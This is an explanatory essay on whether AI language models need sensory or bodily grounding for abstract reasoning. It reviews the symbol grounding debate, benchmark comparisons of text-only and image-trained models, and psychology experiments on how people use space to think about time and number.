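# Does abstract reasoning in AI need spatial or bodily grounding?

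## What grounding, embodiment and abstract reasoning mean

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, grounding is the link between a system's symbols, such as words, and the things those symbols stand for. People build much of that link through their bodies, learning the word "chair" as they see chairs, walk round them and sit on them. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns mostly from written text, and some language models learn only from text. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this limits how well such a system can reason. Some hold that abstract thought, including mathematics and logic, grows out of seeing, moving and handling things, so there must be a limit to how well a system that learns only from text can reason. Others hold that text already contains the structure that abstract reasoning needs, because the people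 who wrote it had seen and handled things. Forecasts of AI capability depend partly on which view is right.

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, March 2026) tests the kind of behaviour in dispute. Annotators wrote descriptions of photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, classrooms and other rooms. Language models then received only these descriptions and answered 485 questions about which wall a piece of furniture stands against, what an observer would have on the left after moving, or whether one object hides another. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model trained only on text, got 80.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

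The score depended heavily on how the description gave directions. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 88.7% with compass points or other fixed landmarks, and 58.7% with directions relative to an observer or an object ("to the left of the bed"), though there were only 46 questions of the second kind. The models repeatedly got one puzzle wrong, in which a person lies on their back with their head to the north and the task is to say which way is their left. The answer is east, but the models tended to say west, presumably because "left" and "west" so often appear together in writing. Jiang and colleagues take errors like this as evidence that the smaller models match word patterns, and they see only early signs of a consistent spatial picture in DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether its score shows an understanding of rooms is a separate question from whether pictures would have raised the score.

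### The terms

Grounding is direct when a system's own sensors or actions connect a word to the thing it names. A child who has bitten into apples has direct grounding for "apple", and a robot that picks them out with a camera has a more limited form of it. Indirect grounding comes through other people's words. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) explains it with dictionary definitions. A learner can get the meaning of "apple" from the sentence "An apple is a round, red fruit", provided that "round", "red" and "fruit" already connect to something in the learner's experience.

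A language model is trained on text by people who have had direct contact with the world. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow and felt how cold it is, as *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) observes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) locates whatever grounding a model has in the traces that such contact leaves in language, which training turns into numerical relations inside the model. This is indirect grounding in the broad sense of the term, but Harnad would not accept it. In his view, a definition only works for a learner who already has some directly grounded words. A language model has none, so its words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text. The two sides mostly agree about the causal chain from snow to writer to text to model. They disagree about whether the chain gives the model's own words a meaning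 or only lets human readers find one there. That is the core of the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols could mean anything if they connect only to other symbols.

The word "grounding" has other uses that cause confusion, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) count five in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A word can connect to a thing in the world, to sensory impressions of that thing, or to other words. Two speakers can "ground" a conversation by checking that they understand each other, and engineers call a chatbot grounded when it looks facts up in a database. The debate about abstract reasoning concerns only the connections to the world and to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between these two as well, because linking a word to a mental image of a dog doesn't explain what links the image to dogs.

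Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, that acts in an environment and senses the results. A fixed camera that recognises faces has direct grounding without embodiment, because it takes in images but never acts. A software agent that runs code and reads the error messages is a borderline case, because it acts and observes the results, but only as text.

A spatial representation is an internal state that tracks the relative positions of things well enough for the system to work out relations nobody stated. If the lamp is left of the sofa and the sofa is left of the door, a system with such a state can infer that the lamp is left of the door. Using spatial words fluently requires less than this. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) tested the two separately in eight models trained only on text and code. In one task, the prompt gave the position,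 size and colour of every shape, and the model only had to convert this into drawing code. In the other, the prompt named an object or a scene, and the model had to decide where the parts went. All eight models did the conversion almost perfectly, but they varied widely in how well they arranged the parts themselves.

Abstract reasoning is drawing conclusions from relations and rules that hold whatever the objects look like. Analogy, logic and mathematics all involve it. If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C, whether the letters stand for planets or debts. This is an example of relational reasoning, the kind of abstract reasoning that deals with how items relate to one another, such as larger than, before or inside. Inferences about the positions of objects can take the same form, which is why some researchers suspect that people use their spatial abilities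 for relational reasoning.

A system can have any of these without the rest. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body, has sensors, keeps a map of the flat, and cannot follow a syllogism. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by searching a store of medical rules, and had no senses at all. The painter Eşref Armağan, blind from birth, draws scenes in linear perspective, so a person can acquire a usable spatial representation without sight (though not, in this case, without touch). Language comes apart from reasoning too. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra, according to the review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

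### How a language model learns, and what the other kinds add

A language model learns by predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context.

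After processing "The sofa stands against the north", a language model in training might give the next word, "wall", a probability of 0.25. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.69. Training repeats this step over an enormous amount of text, which for *GLM-5*, a Chinese model from 2026, was 28.5 trillion tokens according to its developer's page. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "sofa" is close to the one for "armchair". The procedure supplies no picture of a sofa, and whatever the model learns about where sofas stand, it learns because this improves its predictions.

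In the next stage, people or automatic checks grade the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this stage matters for grounding because human feedback gives even a text-only model a causal connection to the world besides the text it has read.

A text-only model goes through all this with text, including code, and no images, audio or video. A vision-language model takes images as well. Developers can train one on pairs of pictures and captions, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog on a lawn" get nearby vectors. Most systems now convert each image into tokens and pass these to a language model, as Xie and Alanwar describe, so pictures arrive in much the same form as words. DeepSeek, for example, bills an image as 384 tokens at most. Whether to call this direct grounding is a matter of taste. The model gets a photograph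 of the sofa instead of a written description, but somebody else took the photograph.

Robot-control models, also called vision-language-action models, take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and produce movement commands, again as tokens. Once such a model runs on a robot or in a simulator, it is embodied, because its commands change what the camera shows next.

### Four things "necessary" can mean

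People who say that abstract reasoning needs grounding may mean any of four things, and evidence against one often leaves the others standing.

The most sweeping claim is that nothing can think without senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, calls this the sense-thought thesis and argues against it. The thesis says that a thinker must have had the capacity to sense at some time, so a single counterexample would refute it, such as a system that never had senses but works out that there are infinitely many primes. Benchmark scores cannot settle whether a system is such a counterexample, because a defender can reply that it only does something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking", or that its text input is itself a sense. Text input does count as sensing on the deliberately broad definition Chalmers adopts.

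A narrower claim is that human beings, built as they are, need senses to develop abstract thought. This does not imply that every thinker needs them. Aquinas, for example, believed that humans need senses to think but angels do not. The claim about humans may well be true. Chalmers knows of no one born without any working sense, bodily senses included, and expects that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Researchers can instead test a weaker form, such as the claim that abstract reasoning needs sight. People blind from birth who reason as well as sighted people are evidence against that claim, but not against the need for senses in general, because a blind child still has touch, hearing and a moving body.

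Brain scans show that reading "kick" activates parts of the brain that control the feet, but as Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, that activity could be a by-product. To show that it is needed to understand the word, an experiment has to disrupt the motor area and find that understanding suffers.

For forecasting, the most important claim is that an AI system needs grounding, images or a body to reach a certain level of performance on a certain task. This claim means little until someone names the task and the level. One text-only model that reaches that level then refutes the claim, but the failure of today's text-only models does not establish it, since a larger or better-trained one might succeed. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a small refutation of this kind. Willison, a programmer,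 had assumed that image input was key to building a great model for web-page design. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, which takes only text, came second on a leaderboard for that work.

The remaining claim is that an AI system needs grounding to reason as people do, however high its scores. A text-only model that matched people's mistakes and judgements, as well as their accuracy, would be evidence against this. So far there is some evidence for it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models rely more than people do on verbal associations to represent abstract concepts, and that larger models came no closer to the human pattern. But those models had also gone through later training on graded answers, which could be the cause instead of learning from text alone. Even if the claim is true, it would not by itself limit what AI can do, since a system could reason differently from people and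 still prove theorems.

Much of the published evidence concerns a weaker claim than any of these, that grounding helps. Chalmers notes that visual imagery helps people with some mathematical problems they could solve without it. It would count against this claim if two models, as alike as possible except that one had image training, scored the same on a wide range of reasoning tasks. If the image-trained model scored higher, the reason would still need explaining. Chalmers predicts that for powerful models the advantage would disappear if the text-only model received everything in the pictures in words. In that case, images contribute extra facts but no new way of reasoning.

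Grounding might also help people learn from less data. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, a tiny fraction of the text GLM-5 was trained on. The senses might explain the difference, but so might the brain that evolution supplies, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why the strongest models are poor evidence

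The strongest current models, including the latest versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, learn from images as well as text, and their developers publish little about the mixture. When one of them solves a hard problem, we can conclude that text and images together were enough, but not that text alone would have been or that the images helped.

Comparing such a model with a text-only one does not solve this problem. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned spatial scenes into detailed written descriptions and asked 3,892 questions about them. People scored 74.4, and random guessing scored 27.3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which takes images, scored 59.5, and the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, scored 43.7. Image training may not explain this 16-point gap, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, data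 and later training, any of which could account for it. The text-only and image-trained versions of one model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored about three points apart.

Cleaner evidence comes from text-only models with published weights, which anyone can run and inspect, and from matched pairs of models with and without vision. GLM-5.2 is text-only, and so is Hy4 Preview, a very large model that Tencent released in August 2026 and that Willison (2026) recorded as having no vision. DeepSeek provided a near-matched pair the same month by releasing a version of V4-Flash that takes images.

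Both kinds of evidence are imperfect. Text-only models train on many captions, coordinates and pieces of code that draw pictures. Nedungadi and colleagues created a small set of drawing commands because models have already trained on so much of the standard web format for graphics. A text-only model may also have learned from text that an image-trained model wrote. In a matched pair, the image-trained version has usually had more training as well as a new kind of data, and adding pictures to a finished language model may not have the same effect as training on them from the start.

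Text-only models to use as test cases are also becoming rarer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was a pure text model, but its successor K2.5, released in January 2026, has vision (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). In September DeepSeek (2026) replaced both versions of V4-Flash with a single model that has built-in image support.

Papers' labels for which models had image training need checking. Qwen3 is a text-only series, and the versions that take images are a separate line, Qwen3-VL. Guo and colleagues correctly use Qwen3 as the text-only side of their comparisons. Jiang and colleagues, however, list Qwen3-8B among the models with image training, and suggest that such training may explain why the Qwen series copes well with questions about physical constraints.

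## The argument that symbols need senses to have meaning

The claim that nothing can think without senses rests more on philosophical argument than on experiment. Its best-known modern source is the question of how the symbols inside a machine could stand for anything.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad discusses programs that work by explicit rules. The symbols in such a symbol system have arbitrary shapes, and the rules for combining them depend only on those shapes. For example, a program that holds "if P then Q" and "P" can write down "Q", whatever P and Q stand for. People can read the results as statements about horses or chess moves, but the program runs the same way whether or not anyone does.

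The philosopher John Searle gave an example of why manipulating symbols by rules might not amount to understanding. He imagined answering questions in Chinese by following rules that match one string of characters to another. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he knows no Chinese and learns none this way. The answers have meaning only for the people who read them, like the words in a book.

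Harnad's own example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The entry for "horse" might lead to "animal" and "hoof", "hoof" to "foot" and "horn", and "horn" back to "animal", so every definition leads only to more words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage, with great difficulty, by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world, as scholars have done to decipher ancient scripts. But Harnad argues that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a program with only symbols is in the same position.

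For a dictionary's definitions to mean anything, some words have to connect to something other than words. Harnad proposed two kinds of internal state that could make this connection. The first is a copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, which lets a system tell two horses apart. The second keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, which lets the system name a horse when it sees one.

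Once "horse" and "stripes" rest on detectors like these, the system can define a zebra as a horse with stripes. Someone who has never seen a zebra could use that definition to recognise one at first sight. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two. Harnad therefore claimed only that the chain of definitions has to end in words tied directly to sensory experience, not that every word must be.

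Harnad suggested using a neural network to learn which features matter. Language models are neural networks too, but his network was to learn from sensory input paired with names, and a text-only model gets no sensory input. It uses vectors where older programs used symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can be stuck relating vectors only to other vectors, just as it can with symbols.

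### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, is talking about an actual window. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on form has no access to what speakers intend, so no amount of text would be enough for it to learn meaning.

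In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it sends a reply B often gave to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this only because A supplies the meaning. Finally a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a large language model of the time, it answered "You're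 not going to get away with this!"

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on a public site, with no examples of what any program does, and then asking it to run one. They admit that this is unfair because the training data lacks the information needed to run a program, and they say that is their point. Colleagues replied that public code includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller granted that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding.

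This concession is larger than it looks, because their definition treats the meaning of a program as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and text can record both. The same is true of much of mathematics. Text can't contain a physical object such as a coconut, so the argument is strongest for words about physical things and much weaker for the formal domains where most tests of abstract reasoning take place.

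Harnad and Bender and Koller write about meaning, but many people draw a conclusion about thought. Chalmers sets out that argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Even if the argument works, it may not apply to models that take images or sound, since a defender of these models can say that they have senses. The argument depends mainly on its second premise, the sense-thought thesis.

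### Could something think without ever sensing?

The thesis requires only that a thinker was once able to sense, so someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking does not refute it. A counterexample would have to be what Chalmers calls a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The thesis is false if such a being is possible, whether or not one exists.

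In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into being fully grown, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because his eyes still work. Chalmers gives a clearer example, an AI system with no inputs of any kind that thinks about arithmetic.

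Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason, which he calls a defeater, to think otherwise. For example, people could imagine water without hydrogen until chemists discovered what water is made of. Similarly, pure thinkers would turn out to be impossible if researchers found that thinking by its nature involves some state that requires sensing.

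Chalmers reviews the theories that might give a reason to believe that thought requires senses. Each has a weak version, about some thoughts, and a strong version, about all thoughts. Only a strong version would rule out the possibility of thinkers without senses.

Strong concept empiricism is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has defended it for humans. Chalmers accepts something like it for "red" but not for "two", and thinks the evidence favours non-sensory representations in mathematics. The evidence concerns only people, and Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory form.

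According to strong externalism, every thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there think "water", they are thinking about that other liquid, even if their brains match ours. His argument is persuasive for "water". Tyler Burge extended the point to any concept, even "two", if the thinker relies on other speakers for the meaning of the word. But Chalmers thinks neither argument rules out that someone who relies on nobody else could think that two plus two is four.

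The extended mind thesis counts tools outside the head, such as a notebook, as part of a person's thinking. Chalmers argued for it with the philosopher Andy Clark. Their argument compares what happens with the notebook to what happens in the head, so it assumes that some thinking happens without tools. Other theories hold that all thought consists partly of bodily processes or motor action. Against these theories, Chalmers relies mainly on recent reviews that find their weak versions much more plausible. He says arithmetic may require mental acts, but it is hard to see why it should require the ability to move.

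Chalmers rightly calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, but they shift the burden of proof. Anyone who says all thought requires senses must now give a reason that applies even to arithmetic. A defender of Harnad can still object that Chalmers assumes what is in dispute, because Harnad asked how symbols get meaning in the first place, and Chalmers describes a being whose thoughts already have it.

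Chalmers sketches an answer in which some concepts get their content from the part they play in the thinker's reasoning. For example, a state might mean "and" because the thinker infers it from P and Q together, and infers either one from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar view about logic from a different starting point. On their view, the relations between logical words fully capture what the words mean, so a model that learned those relations from text might have their full meaning. They don't extend this to words like "dog", because with enough ingenuity anyone can find some mapping between a set of internal states and a set of things in the world. A matching structure therefore does not by itself make the states about those things.

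### What a pure thinker would miss

Chalmers's pure thinker can think that it exists, and it can reason about logic, number, cause, law and truth. It can also speculate about physics, with thoughts such as "there are quantities that stand in these lawful relations". Chalmers calls the concepts in these thoughts structural, and he expects a thinker without any senses to still have them.

A being without senses could not fully possess other concepts, such as "red", "painful" or "loud". Chalmers compares such a being to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly but lacks something that she gains when she leaves. A being without senses would have incomplete concepts of bodily actions too, such as walking and dancing, and incomplete knowledge of how to ride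 a bicycle. It also could not point to something it perceives and think "that one".

The thinker could grasp the mathematical structure of space as physics describes it. But Chalmers is inclined to think that part of our ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it, and the thinker would arguably lack that part. His most important hedge for the question of abstract reasoning is that he does not extend his conclusion from arithmetic to all of mathematics, because geometry raises "tricky issues" about spatial thinking.

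Language models have an advantage over pure thinkers because they receive text. Chalmers imagines giving a pure thinker the ability to understand and produce language, but still no sight, hearing or touch. It could then think about Barack Obama in much the same way as most people, who have only read or heard about him and whose use of the name traces back to him through other people. Its concepts of red and walking would still be incomplete, and arguably so would its spatial concepts.

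### Grounding at second hand

The Obama example is the simplest form of the reply that text already provides grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near any, but people's thoughts about it still refer to it because they learned the term from others, in a chain that goes back to someone who handled it. On this view, a language model is another link in that chain.

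Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, make the case in terms of knowledge instead of meaning. They take from the philosopher Alexander Bird the idea that something already known can be evidence for further knowledge just as well as an observation can, even for someone who wasn't there to observe it. Centuries of writing hold a great deal of such knowledge, so an octopus that read enough of it could learn about the islands without leaving the sea. This is a strong reply to the demand for direct contact, because a historian or an astronomer could hardly work under that demand. It is weaker against Harnad, because Gomes and Shyam define knowledge as justified true belief, and he would deny that an ungrounded system has beliefs.

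Harnad accepts the chain of testimony for people, since it works like his zebra example. But people who learn the word "uranium" have already grounded "metal", "heavy" and "hot" in experience, so he calls a text-only model's verbal grounding parasitic on people's sensorimotor grounding. ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, and he suggests that regularities in language itself, which emerge only at very large scale, help it do so well without understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a language model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from an animal or a person. But they deny that this dependence settles whether its states have meaning, because a state can be about uranium however the information reached it.

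So they need an account of what makes a state about something, regardless of who interprets it. They take one from theories developed for brains, and it has two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carries that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, so it can't misrepresent fire. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both. They respond to edges, and evolution kept them for that reason, so one that fires when no edge is present misrepresents what is there.

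A language model gets its information from text. Its internal states are selected mainly in the later stage of training, when people grade answers partly for truth. Training keeps the states that help the model give true answers, so they have to meet a standard outside language. Prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where the best way to predict the next move is to keep track of the board.

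On this account, meaning depends on a history of selection, and a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine recording everything that millions of people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime, and training a model to predict the next few seconds of the recording. The model's words would be linked in great detail to sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would only ever have predicted records that other beings produced. They also discuss SayCan, a Google system in which a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model never learned from whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body contributed nothing to the meaning of the model's words. Newer robot models do learn from success and failure, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now consider these the most interesting cases.

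In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that the theory was built for animals and does not transfer to language models. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the flies in its environment determine which detectors survive. A language model is instead shaped by human raters, who reward answers that read well to them, so the model only borrows the raters' link to the world. This is a good objection to grading by human opinion, but it is much less convincing when a machine does the grading by running the program the model wrote or checking each step of its proof. The answer then has to work regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

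*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from showing that models refer to things if this is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that reference is not evidence of understanding, since neurons that represent edges do not understand edges. Their result removes one reason for saying that a model's words mean nothing, but leaves open what the model can do with them.

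### Would a model without meaning reason badly?

Even if Harnad is right that the words of a text-only model have no meaning of their own, the model could still be good at analogy or proof. In Searle's example, someone gives perfect answers without understanding any of them. If that is possible, a lack of understanding is no reason to expect bad answers.

Harnad's own definitions and examples suggest that a lack of grounding is least likely to show in formal proof. A symbol system draws conclusions by shape alone, and anyone can check the steps of a formal proof the same way. He lists logical reasoning, mathematics and chess among the skills that seem to work by symbols, and thought rule-based programs were better at formal tasks than at seeing and moving. Finding a proof is harder than checking one, and people often use pictures or physical intuition to decide what to try next. Harnad's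 argument leaves open whether a system can do without these, because it concerns the meaning of the symbols and not the search for a proof.

Analogy depends more on content. To see that a debt is to a borrower as a load is to someone carrying it, a system has to know what debts and loads do to people. Text describes both at length, but if Chalmers is right about red and walking, it may not convey how a load feels on the back. That would matter only for an analogy that depended on the feeling, and only if nobody had described the feeling well enough.

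Harnad's argument does imply that text-only models fail in another way. He judges whether symbols have meaning by whether the system can tell apart, identify and describe the things they refer to. A text-only model fails this test because it cannot pick out a horse in a field. More recently, Harnad has distinguished a test of conversation alone from one that also requires a robot to deal with the world as a person does. Written analogies and proofs fall under the conversation test, which he thinks a system could pass without understanding anything.

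Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would eventually fail in conversation, because people constantly have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. Bender and Koller could reply that these models had learned from graded answers as well as raw text, so they were never trained on form alone. But the same is true of nearly every language model people now use, so the argument wouldn't apply to those models either.

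In the debate slides *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) argues that models need sensory grounding for some kinds of understanding, but not for good enough performance on cognitive tasks. His evidence at the time was weak, mainly that versions of GPT-4 with and without vision scored about the same on standardised exams. His reasoning about Mary is more useful. If she were a perfect reasoner, leaving her black-and-white room might not let her answer any question about colour that she couldn't answer before, though an ordinary person in her place might find some hard questions easier.

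Geometry shows what difference sensory grounding could make. A system with no experience of space can still turn a triangle into coordinates and prove theorems about it by algebra, but it cannot look at the triangle. How much this limits the system depends on how much reasoning, in geometry and elsewhere, relies on looking, and the evidence on that question comes from experiments on people.

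## How people use space to think about time, number and other abstract things

People often use spatial words for things that have no location. A meeting is long, a deadline approaches, prices go up. These phrases may be only figures of speech, but if they reflect how the mind handles time and number, then human abstract thought rests partly on seeing and moving. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, and several of the best-known results have not held up.

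### Three ideas about how it might work

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in the 1980s that people understand abstract things through conceptual metaphors, which are systematic mappings from a concrete "source" domain, such as movement along a path, to an abstract "target" domain, such as time. Lakoff (1993) treats metaphor as primarily a feature of thought, which then shows up in language. On this view, everyday thought contains thousands of these mappings.

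Time as motion is the standard example. In one version the person does the moving:

| On the path | In time |
|---|---|
| where the walker stands | the present |
| places ahead | future events |
| places behind | past events |
| distance to a place | how long until the event |
| walking | time passing |

The mapping matters for reasoning because it lets people apply inferences about space to time. A walker reaches the nearer of two bridges first, so the nearer of two events happens first. A bridge the walker has passed is no longer ahead, so a past event is no longer to come. On Lakoff and Johnson's account, people don't have to learn these facts about time separately, because they already know the corresponding facts about walking.

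In the other version, the person stands still and events come towards them, as in "Christmas is coming". The two versions can lead people to different answers to the same question. If next Wednesday's meeting has been "moved forward two days", which day is the meeting now? People who imagine travelling into the future take "forward" to mean further along the path and say Friday, while people who imagine events approaching take it to mean closer and say Monday. English speakers split roughly evenly between the two answers.

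Other mappings work the same way. Lakoff and Johnson point out that if time is money, and money is a limited resource, then time is a limited resource too. The mapping is only partial, since people can pay back money they borrow but can't return time that someone has given them. The example closest to logic is the container. A marble is either in a box or outside it, never both. *The Body of Evidence* (Hauk and Tschentscher, 2013) describes the proposal that people grasp from experiences like this that a statement is either true or false, never both.

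Barsalou's version of concept empiricism explains thinking differently, as a partial re-creation of perception. In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), he proposes that attention picks out part of what a person perceives and stores it in long-term memory. Thinking about a chair later means partly re-creating, or simulating, the state of seeing or sitting on one. Abstract concepts are harder to explain this way, and he builds them from combinations of physical and inner events. To check whether "the cup is on the table" is true, for example, someone might imagine the cup on the table, look, and find that the two match. Many such matches could add up to a concept of truth. *Perceiving abstract concepts* (1999), a commentary published with Barsalou's article, objected that the theory gives no clear, testable prediction about what people should simulate for a particular abstract concept.

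In Barsalou's theory, concepts are modal, meaning that they keep the format of a sense such as sight or touch. On the rival, amodal view, the brain converts sensory input into a separate format and thinks in that format, which Barsalou (2003) illustrates with a list of features. If people's concepts are amodal, an AI system that acquired the same features from text might not be missing anything essential to reasoning.

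The neuroscientist Vincent Walsh proposed the third idea, that people process space, time and number with one system for magnitudes. None of the three is built out of another, so space has no special role. Researchers usually take this to predict that judgements of distance and duration will interfere with each other about equally. Conceptual metaphor theory predicts that space will affect judgements of time much more than time affects judgements of space, because people use space to think about time and rarely the reverse.

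### Do longer lines seem to last longer?

Talking about time in spatial words doesn't prove that people think about it spatially, so Casasanto and Boroditsky (2003), in *Do we think about time in terms of space?*, designed a test without language. Nine people at MIT watched lines grow across a computer screen. The lines combined nine lengths, from 200 to 800 pixels, with nine durations, from one to five seconds, in every possible pairing, so length gave no clue to duration. After each line, an icon showed participants whether to reproduce its length, by moving the mouse, or its duration, by clicking twice with the right interval between clicks.

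Length distorted participants' judgements of time. They judged lines that lasted three seconds on average to have lasted about 2.6 seconds if the lines were short and 3.0 seconds if they were long. Duration had no significant effect on judgements of length. Participants judged the slowest lines to be only about 12 pixels longer than the briefest, in a range of 600. The same one-way pattern appeared when participants knew in advance which quantity to judge, when the lines grew from right to left, and when a moving dot replaced the line. It also appeared, more weakly, with lines that did not move. The full report, *Time in the mind* (2008), concluded that people may build their ideas of things they can't see or touch partly from physical experience.

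Later tests have given less support to the one-way pattern. In *Space–time interference between the length and duration of static lines*, Bratzke and Ulrich (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 73 students in total, publishing their plan before collecting data. They used stationary lines because a line that grows further in the same time also grows faster, so people might be judging speed. Participants marked their answers on a scale from "very short" to "very long".

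In the first experiment, participants learned whether to judge length or duration only after seeing the line. Duration ratings were about 5 points out of 100 higher for the longest lines than for the shortest, and length ratings were about 2 points higher for the lines shown for the most time than for those shown for the least. In the second experiment, participants knew in advance which quantity to judge, and both effects were about 2 points. In the third, which used Casasanto and Boroditsky's original durations, length had no reliable effect on judged duration, but duration still had a small effect on judged length. Bratzke and Ulrich also cite a preregistered replication of the original experiment, including its growing lines, that found no consistent asymmetry between the two effects.

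Part of the disagreement comes from how the data were averaged. Casasanto and Boroditsky reported that line length explained 94% of the variation in estimated duration, but they first averaged the estimates over all nine people, which removes most of the noise. In Bratzke and Ulrich's first experiment, the equivalent figure was 86% with everyone averaged together and about 20% for a typical individual. The effect is real in that experiment, but much smaller than 86% suggests.

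Other studies have also found effects in both directions. *Time Is Not More Abstract Than Space in Sound* reports that when people judged moving sounds, distance affected perceived duration and duration affected perceived distance. Bratzke (2024), in *Ebbinghaus, Müller-Lyer, and Ponzo*, found two-way effects with three visual illusions that make things look bigger than they are. *Space and time in the child's mind*, however, reports that distance disturbed Dutch and Brazilian children's judgements of duration more than duration disturbed their judgements of distance.

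People may estimate by combining what they remember with an expectation that longer distances take longer, so the vaguer memory gets pulled towards the clearer one. People usually judge length by sight more precisely than time, which would produce the original pattern without any metaphor. Bratzke and Ulrich's results don't fit this explanation neatly either, because their participants found duration harder to judge in all three experiments, but length influenced duration more than the reverse in only one. Bratzke and Ulrich suggest that metaphor theory may still explain effects with words and symbols, and that the effects with lines arise in memory, perhaps partly through a common scale like Walsh's.

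I think these experiments are all weak evidence about reasoning. Misjudging three seconds as 2.6 is a perceptual error, which is different from working out that Tuesday's deadline falls before Thursday's flight.

Language may also determine which spatial quantity people use to think about time. English speakers talk about a long night, while Greek speakers are more likely to talk about a big one. In *The long and small of it*, Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2026) gave speakers of both languages nonverbal duration tests and concluded that the way people talk about time shapes how they estimate it. If so, some of the link people make between space and time comes from language, and a learner could pick up that part from text.

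### Small numbers on the left, the past on the left

The best-known evidence on number is the SNARC effect (spatial–numerical association of response codes). In the usual experiment, people press one of two keys to say whether a digit is odd or even. They answer faster with the left hand for small digits and with the right hand for large ones, even though the task doesn't depend on the number's magnitude. The usual explanation is that people have a mental number line with small numbers on the left.

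Whether people associate small numbers with the left or the right depends on how they read. Dalmaso, Schnapper and Vicovaro (2022), in *When time stands upright*, describe a comparison of three groups. Canadians, who read both words and numbers from left to right, associated small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. Palestinians, who read both from right to left, showed the reverse. Israelis, who read words from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed neither. The direction of the association is therefore not set by the structure of the human body.

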